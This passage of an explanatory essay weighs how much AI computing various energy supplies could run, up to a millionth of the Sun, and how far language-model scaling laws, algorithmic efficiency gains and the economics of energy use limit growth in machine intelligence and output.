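Cannell later used this to argue against a sudden "takeoff", in which an AI slightly smarter than humans quickly makes itself enormously more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has warned of such a takeoff, had said that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. That would let hardware improve a millionfold after it matched the brain, but if Cannell is right, conventional hardware would have almost no room left to improve.

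*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes Cannell's physics. A computer can in principle recover most of the energy that represents a bit, and lose only kT ln 2 when it erases the bit. The minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally is then less than 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's analogue synapse needs about 6,000. Moving a bit also has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which lose the energy of every signal, and agreed that he should say so more consistently.

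With that qualification, his claim is an engineering judgement about the machines people know how to build. It agrees quite well with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule at 16 bits for the best future CMOS chips. That is close to the 5 × 10¹⁴ that Sharma's figures imply for the brain.

Even if chips never become more efficient than the brain, the builders of an AI can buy more power. The brain had to evolve on a limited food supply, but a company can spend hundreds of times as much energy on each artificial mind if the work is worth more than the electricity costs. A brain-equivalent running at 10 kW uses 87,600 kWh a year, which costs $8,760 at 10 cents per kWh, much less than a typical salary in a rich country.

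Cannell doesn't dispute this. He estimates that a human-scale agent would need about 1 kW or less on the graphics processors (GPUs) of 2021, and thinks memory would be a bigger problem than arithmetic. One GPU could perform enough operations for a brain-sized network but has less than a thousandth of the memory needed. The network's connections hold about 10¹⁵ bits, and reading them all from memory chips 3 cm away, a hundred times a second, would take 300 kW. But with about a thousand GPUs, a company could store the network and run a thousand copies at once, all sharing each reading.

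Cannell says the world could support billions of these agents without dramatically increasing its power production. This is optimistic, since three billion of them would need 3 × 10¹² W, most of the electricity the world now generates. Buying more power would work for a million agents, but billions would require a much larger grid or more efficient chips.

### Brain-equivalents on Earth and near the Sun

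Sharma, in a preprint of May 2026, turned these estimates into what he calls the Cognitive Kardashev Scale. He works out the rate of computing from C = f × P × η and divides by the rate of one brain:

N = (f × P × η) / C_brain

Here N is the number of brain-equivalents. With η = 10¹² FLOP per joule and C_brain = 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, each brain-equivalent uses 10 kW, so N is the computers' power in watts divided by 10,000. The table assumes that all the power goes to computing (f = 1) and that the world population is 8.1 billion. The last column shows what the same power would run if computers were as efficient as brains.

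| Power supply | Watts | Brain-equivalents at 10 kW | Multiple of humanity | Multiple of humanity at 20 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres, 2025 | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 5.5 million | 0.0007 | 0.3 |
| World electricity | 3.5 × 10¹² | 350 million | 0.04 | 22 |
| 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 15 | 7,400 |
| Sagan's Type I | 10¹⁶ | 10¹² | 120 | 62,000 |
| A millionth of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 4.7 million | 2.3 billion |
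| The whole Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²² | 4.7 trillion | 2.3 quadrillion |

The row for data centres is an upper limit, because much of their equipment does not run AI. Sharma assumes that 5–30% of their computing was suitable for AI in 2024. After allowing for cooling, he gets 1.8 × 10²¹ to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP per second, or roughly 200,000 to a million brain-equivalents. His later statement that the Earth already has "tens of millions" of them does not match this calculation.

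At 10 kW per brain-equivalent, a millionth of the Sun's output would run nearly five million times as many brain-equivalents as there are people. Musk's June claim of more than a million times humanity's intelligence is therefore correct by head count, though that may not be a good measure of intelligence. His larger claim, of quadrillions of times humanity's intelligence from a small part of the Sun's energy, is wrong even by that measure. The entire Sun would run 4.7 trillion times as many brain-equivalents as there are people. Even with computers as efficient as brains, one quadrillion times would take more than two-fifths of the Sun's output.

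On Earth, 1% of the absorbed sunlight, or 1.2 × 10¹⁵ W, would power about 15 times the computing of all human brains. If that figure is instead the most heat that people are willing to add to the planet, the amount of computing depends on the source of electricity. Within that limit, nuclear plants could power about 6 times the computing of all human brains, and solar panels on dark ground about 30 times.

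More efficient chips would greatly reduce the power needed for computing on this scale. Sharma considers a world of 10 billion people, each with computing equivalent to one brain. At present efficiency, this would take 10¹⁴ W, five times present primary energy use. At 10¹³ FLOP per joule, it would take half of present use, and at 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, a twentieth.

Because the formula only multiplies and divides, a tenfold error in any assumption changes the results by a factor of ten. The next table gives the results as multiples of humanity, with the less favourable value first.

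| Assumption changed tenfold | 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs | A millionth of the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Chip efficiency (10¹¹ or 10¹³ FLOP per joule) | 1.5 or 150 | 470,000 or 47 million |
| Brain's computing rate (10¹⁷ or 10¹⁵ FLOP per second) | 1.5 or 150 | 470,000 or 47 million |
| Share of power used for computing (10%; it cannot exceed 100%) | 1.5 | 470,000 |
| Power supply (a tenth or ten times as much) | 1.5 or 150 | 470,000 or 47 million |
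| Chip efficiency and brain's rate together | 0.15 or 1,500 | 47,000 or 470 million |

A single unfavourable tenfold error would bring Musk's head count below a million humanities, and the brain's computing rate alone is uncertain by that much. An error in chip efficiency is more likely to mean that his count is too low, since efficiency is still rising. Using ten times the power is not realistic on Earth, because the added heat could set off a runaway greenhouse effect.

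The ratio of brain-equivalents in space to those on Earth is much more certain than either number, because it doesn't depend on the brain's computing rate. If builders use the same chips in both places, a millionth of the Sun's output can run about 320,000 times as many brain-equivalents as 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

These counts include the energy to run AI systems but not to train them. Sharma puts one of the largest training runs of 2026 at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes about 83 GWh at 10¹² FLOP per joule. A brain working at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would need about 950 years to do as many operations. A person's brain uses about 5 MWh in its first thirty years, so the training run takes about 16,000 times as much energy. But a developer can copy a trained system, while every person has to learn from scratch. Spread over a billion copies, 83 GWh comes to 83 Wh each, enough to run each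 copy for about half a minute at 10 kW.

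## How much ability more computing buys

The number of brain-equivalents measures how much computing a power supply could run, but not what that computing could accomplish. Researchers study that question with scaling experiments.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Researchers measure its predictions by the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that always gave that token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Part of the loss is irreducible, because no model can predict every word a writer will choose.

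To find a scaling law, researchers train models of several sizes, note the lowest loss they can reach with each amount of computing C, and fit a curve of the form

L = L₀ + a × C^(−α)

Here L₀ is the irreducible loss, and the fit determines a and α. The second term is a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing shrinks it by the same percentage.

Jared Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI made scaling laws famous in 2020. They recommended using most of any extra computing to make models larger. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind corrected this advice, finding that the model and its training text should grow in equal proportion.

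The exponent α is small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.093 from its own experiments and gives Hoffmann's figure as 0.154, which came from different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens.

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.9, of which 1.9 is irreducible (the value Gundlach and colleagues use) and 1.0 is reducible. Ten times as much computing multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.093), or 0.81, so the total loss falls to 2.71. The probability that the model typically gives to the right token rises from 5.5% to 6.7%, and even unlimited computing would raise it only to 15%. With Hoffmann's exponent, the tenfold increase cuts the reducible loss by 30% instead of 19%. Halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times as much computing with the exponent of 0.093 and 90 times as much with Hoffmann's.

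A millionth of the Sun's output is about 7 billion times the power of today's data centres. If training compute grew in proportion and the laws held that far, the reducible loss would fall to an eighth of its present value with the smaller exponent, or to a thirty-third with the larger. But Hoffmann's recipe would then require about 84,000 times as much training text. Developers already train on trillions of tokens, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and more power does not produce more human writing. Models can write training text, but it is unclear how much that can add to the supply. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow rapid progress without stopping it.

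### From better predictions to greater ability

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, so it measures what the model can do only indirectly. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared the scores of 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. After allowing for release date and developer, they found that ten times the training computing multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.2. A score of 50% would rise to 69%, and a score of 90% would rise to 95%.

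Among the highest-scoring models, computing explained 80–90% of performance. The computing used to train the leading model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period. These comparisons are between commercial products and were not controlled experiments, so some of the performance attributed to computing may come from other things that large budgets buy.

A test score cannot exceed 100%, so gains on any one test must eventually level off. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore fits S-shaped curves, which flatten at the top, to the scores of about 7,000 versions of models on six tests. To compare models over a wider range, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 tests into one scale with no maximum. Each model is given an ability and each test a difficulty, and the model's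 expected score depends on the gap between them. GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

To isolate the effect of computing, Ho's team then compared larger and smaller models within three of Meta's Llama families, since the models in a family share the same methods and data. Ten times the computing added about 0.39 to ability. At that rate, a developer who kept GPT-4's methods would have needed about 500 times the computing to match GPT-5.

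Ability on this scale also predicts a model's time horizon fairly well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, defines the time horizon as how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. An extra 0.39 of ability corresponds to a time horizon about four times as long, a larger gain than under Musk's rule that ten times the computing doubles intelligence.

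Whether Musk's June claim is right depends on the choice of scale. Extending these fits to 7 billion times the computing adds 3.8 to ability, or between three and four jumps like the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and makes the time horizon 1.3 million times as long. Musk's "million times" is therefore about right for the time horizon but has no clear meaning on the ability scale. Neither extrapolation is reliable, because the Llama models cover only a small part of that range. Differences between the three families' slopes alone would change the 1.3 million to anything from 23,000 to 18 million.

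### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

After a model has learned from text, developers improve it by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and the training process rewards successful attempts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out how performance depends on the computing used at this stage. They trained models mainly on mathematics and tested them on 1,000 problems they had held back. An S-shaped curve fitted the results:

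R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is its starting value and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the amount of computing needed for half the possible gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, a value chosen for illustration, ten times C_mid achieves 91% of the gain and a hundred times achieves 99%, so the second tenfold increase adds only 8 percentage points.

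Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-hour run, and it closely predicted the second half. Their best method had a ceiling of 61% on a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). Computing one layer more precisely had raised the ceiling from 52%. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a larger model overtook the smaller one using a sixth as much RL computing. The gains from more computing at this stage therefore reach a limit unless developers also improve the method or enlarge the model.

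That limit is hard to predict. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with one that keeps rising by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in computing, and both fitted the data almost perfectly. Forecasts for up to twice the computing held up well in mathematics but were less reliable in coding and planning. A millionth of the Sun's output would power a far larger increase than that.

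Developers can also use more computing each time a model answers a question, by letting it reason for longer or try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time would have a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and someone has to recognise the right answer, which is easy for a proof that a computer can check but hard for a business plan.

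In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training computing. On the ability scale from his team's earlier paper, OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, scores 2.28, while GPT-4.5, a later model that doesn't reason this way, scores 2.09. These comparisons can't separate the effect of longer answers from the effect of the reinforcement learning that taught the models to use them.

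A model is trained once, but longer answers use extra energy every time. If each answer takes ten times as much computing, the same power supply can run only a tenth as many copies of the model answering at the same pace. A developer with a fixed amount of power has to choose between better answers and more of them.

### The same ability from less computing

Better methods and data also let developers reach a given ability with less computing. Researchers usually express this improvement as an annual factor. If the factor is three, matching a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train last year would take 10²⁶ FLOP this year.

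The best-known estimate comes from an earlier study led by Ho. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the computing needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of about three each year, based on a statistical model fitted to results from 230 language models, with data from 2012 to 2023. The uncertainty is large, partly because the analysis treats all developers at a given date as equally good.

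In December 2025, Ho's team used its combined ability scale to make a newer estimate. The researchers estimated from the Llama families how much ability computing adds, then attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models, 0.297 a year, to better methods and data. Ability rises by 0.168 for each unit of ln C, so the better methods and data were equivalent to 0.297/0.168 = 1.77 units a year, or multiplying computing by e^1.77, about 6, each year. The three families gave values from 1 to 50 times a year.

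*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, tracked how quickly the least training computing needed to reach each of a series of existing ability levels fell. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. The paper forecast a 20-fold decline for the following year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

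Matching an existing model's abilities can take much less computing than reaching them first, because a small model can learn from the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the computing. That 3% excludes the computing used to train the larger model, so MIRI's figures don't show how quickly anyone could reach abilities that no model yet has.

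A controlled experiment gave a much lower figure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with each combination of the public methods and public text collections of 2019 to 2025. With at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, better data gave a 12-fold gain over the period and better models gave a 3.7-fold gain. The combined gain was 1.57-fold a year. The experiment left out RL, text written by AI and anything companies keep secret.

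Lasting efficiency gains could replace a great deal of power. If efficiency tripled every year, it would rise about 19-millionfold in a little over 15 years (3^15.3 is about 19 million). Power would have to grow by the same factor to go from humanity's present energy use to a millionth of the Sun's output.

| Estimate | Basis | Yearly gain | Years to reach 19 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 37 |
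| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Published models, 2012–2023 | 3× | 15 |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models on the combined scale | 6× | 9 |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess for all training | 10× | 7 |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 4–6 |

There is reason to doubt that any of these rates will last. Sharma's example of a large training run in 2026 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 83 GWh. A 19-millionfold gain in efficiency would reduce this to 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and 4.4 kWh. By Sharma's estimate, a human brain does that much computing in 26 minutes. People take years to learn a profession, even with brains that evolution has prepared for learning, so a gain that large would require training to become far more efficient than human education.

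The figures also cover only training. The number of minds a power supply can run depends on how much computing each answer takes, which may fall at a different rate than the computing needed for training.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some efficiency gains depend on having more computing. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold improvement that the threefold estimate implies for 2012–2023. When they changed the components of a small model one at a time, most changes gave less than a twofold gain. All the changes they tested combined gave less than a tenfold gain.

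The transformer, the design behind most current language models, was also compared with the older LSTM at increasing scales. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing to reach an easy target for the loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's loss falls more steeply as computing grows, so its advantage widens with scale.

The gains that Gundlach and colleagues could identify came to 3,360-fold when extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that total came from two changes, the transformer and Hoffmann's rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text. Both help more at larger scales, so a developer that had never increased its computing would have gained much less from the same discoveries.

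The extrapolation covers about five powers of ten, which Ho considers a serious weakness. He also notes that AI became more capable over the year before he wrote, although training computing had grown little, and he thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Patel and Han's 12-fold gain from data also appeared in very small models. They suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text as well.

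If Gundlach and colleagues are even partly right, some of the measured improvement in algorithms happened because computing was growing at the same time. As they point out, limits on energy would then slow progress in algorithms too. Fifteen years of better methods therefore could not simply replace a 19-millionfold increase in power.

### More minds, faster minds and better minds

"A million times the intelligence" could mean a million times as many minds, minds that think a million times faster, or minds that are far better at thinking. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called these collective, speed and quality superintelligence. The minds in a collective superintelligence together far outperform any existing system. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

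A developer that already has a capable model and enough chips can run more minds by using more power. Musk's figure of a million humanities is a count of minds.

More power makes a model faster only up to a point. A developer can divide a model among more chips so that each token takes less time, but most language models produce their tokens one after another, and the chips must exchange data at every step. As chips are added, communication eventually takes longer than arithmetic, and extra power is useful only for running more copies. The limit is tighter for a mind spread across a large structure in space, because signals take longer to cross it.

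Better minds are the hardest of the three to get from more power. More computing can improve a model through training or longer answers, but with diminishing returns, and good data and methods also matter. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) illustrates the difference between more minds and better ones with the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Standard economic models of research imply that enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

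### Whether many minds are enough

A million AI researchers would make discoveries less than a million times as fast as one, because many would duplicate each other's work and ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. Tadepalli's model represents duplication by making the rate of progress proportional to R^λ, where R is research output and λ is at most 1. If λ were 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, a million times the research output would give a thousand times the rate of progress.

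Tasks that AI cannot do are a further obstacle. In Tadepalli's model, research needs many kinds of task, and people do whatever the machines cannot. If AI can do a share s of the tasks, even an unlimited number of copies raises research output by at most

(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. With his value of 0.61, the maximum is about 6 times when AI can do half the tasks, 370 times at 90% and 130,000 times at 99%. More power increases the number of copies but does not raise s, so beyond a certain point a more capable model is worth more than any number of additional copies.

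Experiments also take time. If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting for cells to grow or machines to run, and that wait can't be shortened, even infinitely many minds could finish the project at most ten times faster. Better minds might need fewer experiments, but extra copies of the same mind would mostly be waiting for the same results.

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra nevertheless expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent technologies radically faster than people could. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes her prediction that they would develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light within a year or two. The delays from experiments do not refute the general idea. Even a tenfold acceleration would transform the world by fitting a century of technological progress into a decade.

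Her timetable is harder to defend because it assumes that a lack of skilled workers is the main obstacle to these technologies. Epoch AI says people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but have rarely worked out how difficult particular technologies are to build. It proposes asking how long a specified number of AI workers would need to build each one. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too.

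A large population of AI researchers might also improve AI itself without using more power. Tadepalli estimates the chance of a self-sustaining acceleration with computing and human labour held fixed. In his model, this requires AI both to take over further research tasks quickly enough and to get more research out of each unit of computing. The critical quantity for efficiency is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If this number is above one, each improvement enables more than enough extra research to produce the next. His central estimate is 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52, and the acceleration occurs in 49% of his simulations.

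That result may be too favourable because the model leaves out shortages of computing for training and experiments, which would matter most if large gains appear only at large scale. Ho thinks these shortages make a runaway acceleration less likely but do not rule it out. He gives about a 15% chance that automated AI research would improve training efficiency 100,000-fold in one year.

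## Energy use and economic output over time

The question of whether better methods can replace more power applies to whole economies as well as AI, and the data for economies cover two centuries. Our World in Data's *Energy Production and Consumption* (2020) charts world primary energy use from 1800. According to Our World in Data's *Energy mix*, figures for the years before 1965 are based on estimates by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, and later figures come mainly from an industry review that counts only commercially traded energy.

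| Year | World energy use (W) | Population | Watts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 6.5 × 10¹¹ | 1.0 billion | 650 |
| 1900 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 1.6 billion | 850 |
| 1965 | 5.0 × 10¹² | 3.3 billion | 1,500 |
| 2024 | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 8.1 billion | 2,500 |

The last two rows leave out the firewood and crop waste that people gather for themselves, so the table slightly understates growth. Historical series from different researchers agree fairly well. For commercial fuels, Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World energy consumption 1800-2000* puts consumption less than 7% below other researchers' figures for production.

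World energy use grew about 31-fold between 1800 and 2024, or 1.5% a year. Growth averaged 0.8% a year in the nineteenth century and 2.4% from 1965 to 2024. Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011) gives a higher figure for the United States, 2.9% a year since 1650. That record starts from a few small colonies, so it is a poor guide to the world. At 2.9% a year, world energy use would have grown about 600-fold since 1800.

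More than half of the growth in energy use since 1965 came from population, which rose 2.4-fold while average energy use per person rose 1.7-fold. People in the countries that use the most energy per person, such as Qatar, Iceland and Canada, use up to 100 times as much as people in some of the poorest countries.

### Output per unit of energy

Economic output has grown faster than energy use. Murphy reports that the energy used per inflation-adjusted dollar of world output has fallen by about 1.1% a year. If energy use rises by 2% a year and energy per dollar falls by 1%, output grows by about 3%. Producing a dollar of output now takes roughly 6.5 million joules, or 1.8 kWh.

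Economists call this pattern relative decoupling. In absolute decoupling, energy use falls while output rises. Our World in Data notes that energy use is falling in many richer countries. Britain and Germany, for example, use less energy than they did in 2000 and produce more.

A country can also cut its own energy use by importing steel instead of making it. To correct for this, researchers add the energy that other countries used to make its imports and subtract the energy it used to make its exports. Murphy cites a study which found that much of Switzerland's decoupling could result from outsourcing industry. National figures without this correction are therefore weak evidence of absolute decoupling.

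Trade cannot explain the 1.1% annual fall in the world's energy use per dollar of output, because the world as a whole cannot outsource production. But the world has not achieved absolute decoupling. Its energy use has risen almost every year for more than half a century, and the exceptions (the early 1980s, 2009 and 2020) coincided with economic downturns.

Efficiency may save less energy than engineers expect because of the rebound effect. Suppose a new engine uses 20% less fuel per kilometre, and its owner drives 10% farther because each kilometre costs less. Fuel use falls to 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 of its old level, so the saving is 12% instead of 20%. The rebound, which is the share of the expected saving that is lost, is 40%. The owner may also spend the money saved on something else that takes energy to make. If the total rebound exceeded 100%, greater efficiency would raise energy use.

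Jarvis and King (2023) suggest that the best place to look for rebound is the relation between world energy use and world output, because global totals leave nothing out. But those totals alone can't give the size of the rebound, because they don't show how much energy people would have used without more efficient machines. Murphy cites one study which found that greater use offset the efficiency gains and that absolute decoupling appeared to be impossible. That fits the world's record so far, but the record comes from growing economies with cheap fuel, so it is weak evidence of what people would do if energy became scarce.

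Efficiency gains also run out. Electric motors already turn 80–90% of their electricity into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. At 1.1% a year, a threefold improvement would take about a century. Energy per dollar could keep falling for longer if people spent more of their income on counselling, fine art and other things that use little energy for their price. Computing has much more room to improve than lighting, since ordinary chips may be a factor of about three million from their limit.

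### A test of exponential growth

Sebastián Gurovich, an astronomer in Córdoba, Argentina, claims to have refuted exponential energy growth statistically. Gurovich (2026), in *Kardashev's Conundrum*, used 60 annual figures for world energy use, from 4.95 terawatts in 1965 to 20.16 terawatts in 2024. He compared them with three curves:

- exponential growth at 1% a year, the rate Kardashev had assumed
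- exponential growth at whatever rate fits best
- a straight line, which adds the same number of watts every year

Growth of 1% a year from the 1965 figure would give 8.9 terawatts in 2024, less than half the actual value. The best-fitting exponential grows by 2.01% a year and the best-fitting line by 0.244 terawatts a year, and each accounts for 98.7% of the variation. Gurovich also compared these two models on a standard measure of how well a model predicts data. The line scored 5.5 points better, but the standard error of that difference was about 18, so he concluded that the data could not show which model was better.

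The test therefore rejects growth at 1% a year but not exponential growth in general. As further evidence against exponential growth, Gurovich notes that energy use fell in some years, which a formula with constant positive growth cannot reproduce, and that fast growth in one year tends to continue into the next. Neither is strong evidence against a long-run exponential trend, which requires only that the average growth rate stay roughly constant over decades. It can do so even as booms and recessions push energy use above and below the curve.

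A better reason to doubt a constant rate is that growth has slowed. Adding 0.244 terawatts was a 4.9% increase in 1965 and a 1.2% increase in 2024, and Our World in Data puts recent growth at 1–2% a year. But the straight line works only for this period. Extended backwards from 1965, it reaches zero in the mid-1940s, although people were using energy then.

Sixty years of data also cannot show which curve the next thousand years will follow. Gurovich's linear fit would take 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years to reach the output of the Sun, far longer than the Sun will last, while his exponential fit would reach it around the year 3547. He rules out the exponential because its waste heat would make the Earth uninhabitable, but this is a physical argument, not a result of his test. From this he concludes that Dyson spheres are unlikely to exist, though he acknowledges that expansion beyond the home planet could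 restore exponential growth. Musk proposes such an expansion, so the preprint is little evidence against him.

### Energy's share of costs

Even a perfect correlation between energy use and output would not show which drives the other. Economists who think energy matters little for growth usually start from its small share of costs. A profit-maximising firm buys energy until one more dollar's worth adds only a dollar to output. If an economy spends 10% of its income on energy, 1% more energy adds about 0.1% to output. By this reasoning, energy use rising by 2% a year contributes 0.2 percentage points of the 3% annual growth in world output.

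Jarvis and King describe the dispute over this argument as long and unresolved. Opponents such as Robert Ayres and Reiner Kümmel emphasise that all economic activity needs energy. A machine without power produces nothing, however little its power usually costs, so they think energy's share of costs understates what it contributes.

A model with two inputs shows how both sides could be right. Let E be energy and N everything else, including labour, machines and know-how. Output is

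Y = (a × E^ρ + (1 − a) × N^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If energy becomes 1% more expensive relative to other inputs, users cut the ratio of energy to other inputs by σ%. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = E^a × N^(1−a).

Suppose E, N and Y all start at 1 and a = 0.1, so that energy takes 10% of costs. N then grows a hundredfold while E stays fixed. If σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5 and output rises to (0.1 + 0.9 × 10)², or about 83. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and output rises to only 1/(0.1 + 0.9/100), or about 9.2.

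| Substitution | σ | Output | Energy's share of costs | Highest output that more N can give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 83 | 1% | No limit |
| Cobb–Douglas | 1 | 63 | 10% | No limit |
| Hard | 0.5 | 9.2 | 92% | 10 |
| Very hard | 0.2 | 1.8 | Nearly 100% | 1.8 |

When substitution is hard and energy is scarce, people have plenty of everything else and compete for energy until it takes nearly all of their spending. Yet all four economies started with the same 10% energy share, and 1% more energy would at first have added 0.1% to output in each. The share is a good guide to the effect of small changes, but the effect of a large change depends on σ, which can't be inferred from the share. David Stern draws a similar distinction in his 2011 survey, concluding that energy limits growth strongly when it is scarce and much less when it is abundant.

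The value of σ also depends on the time allowed. If a factory loses half its electricity tomorrow, its owners can do little at first, but over thirty years they can replace the machines and redesign the product. The historical fall in energy per dollar isn't enough to determine σ, because it could come from easy substitution or from machines that get more out of each joule. In the formula, a tenfold gain in efficiency has the same effect as ten times the energy. With σ = 0.5, it would raise output from 9.2 to 53.

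### Murphy and the economist

Tom Murphy thinks a fixed energy supply would eventually stop economic growth. *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* (Do the Math; reprinted by Resilience, 2012) reconstructs a dinner conversation in which he made this case to an unnamed economics professor. They agreed to consider only the Earth, and the economist accepted that waste heat must cap energy use within centuries.

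Energy costs roughly 10% of GDP, and Murphy argued that this share must fall towards zero if the amount of energy is fixed and GDP keeps growing. But if energy became almost free, one person could buy all of it. Others, who also need energy, would bid the price up again, so the share must have a floor, which the economist suggested was 1%. Once energy reaches that floor, Murphy said, further growth in the other 99% would only push up the price of energy, which is inflation, not real growth.

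Murphy's later article in Nature Physics applies the argument to all physical goods. If these goods make up half of the economy when their supply stops growing, and total output still grows tenfold each century, their share falls to 5% after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food and materials would then be practically free, which he considers absurd because they are scarce and necessary. He expects the share of non-physical activities to stop rising at some level. If that level were 75%, an economy that began half physical could only double in size.

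The economist Robin Hanson showed in *Murphy on Growth Limits*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that this does not follow. His counterexample is the Cobb–Douglas function, in the second row of the table. Energy's share never falls below 10%, yet output rises 63-fold and would keep rising with N. Energy becomes 63 times as expensive in real terms, but incomes also rise 63-fold, so people spend the same share on it and have much more of everything else. Output can therefore grow forever even if energy's share never falls below a fixed minimum. Growth does stop in the rows where substitution is hard, but there energy's share rises towards 100%. Murphy could have reached his conclusion by arguing that σ is below 1, but he would have needed evidence for that.

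Noah Smith, an economist trained in physics, replied on Noahpinion that air is vital, finite and free, and that nobody has managed to buy it all. His example shows that necessary things need not be expensive. But there is much more air than people want to breathe, and Murphy was describing a world in which people would use more energy if they could get it.

The more basic reply is that GDP measures value. In an earlier argument with Hanson, Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib (2009) that "Economics is about value, not matter". If a better novel or medicine takes no more energy than the old one, real output has grown. Murphy's economist made the same point with a dessert whose presentation keeps improving, and suggested that virtual mansions might be luxuries that need little energy. Murphy objected that some people would refuse to live in a simulation. Smith and Hanson both answered that total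 output can grow even if some people's consumption doesn't.

In an epilogue, Murphy conceded that life could keep improving with fixed energy, perhaps for thousands of years, and that one could call this growth, but he doubted that it would continue at 2% a year. Smith took this as conceding the whole argument. Murphy did give up the claim that growth must stop when energy use stops growing, but his doubt about the rate remains, and Hanson shares it.

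### Growth over ten thousand years

In *Limits To Growth*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson bases his own case for a limit on the number of atoms available rather than on energy prices. If the world economy kept doubling every 15 years, as he estimated it was doing in 2009, it would be 10²⁰⁰ times as large after 10,000 years. Our galaxy has about 10⁷⁰ atoms and holds most of the matter within a million light years, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living.

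Holden Karnofsky reached a similar result in *This Can't Go On*, assuming 2% annual growth. After 8,200 years, the economy would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size, which is more than one of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy. He concludes that growth of a few per cent a year is temporary. It may stagnate, end in a catastrophe, or speed up enormously before reaching its limits.

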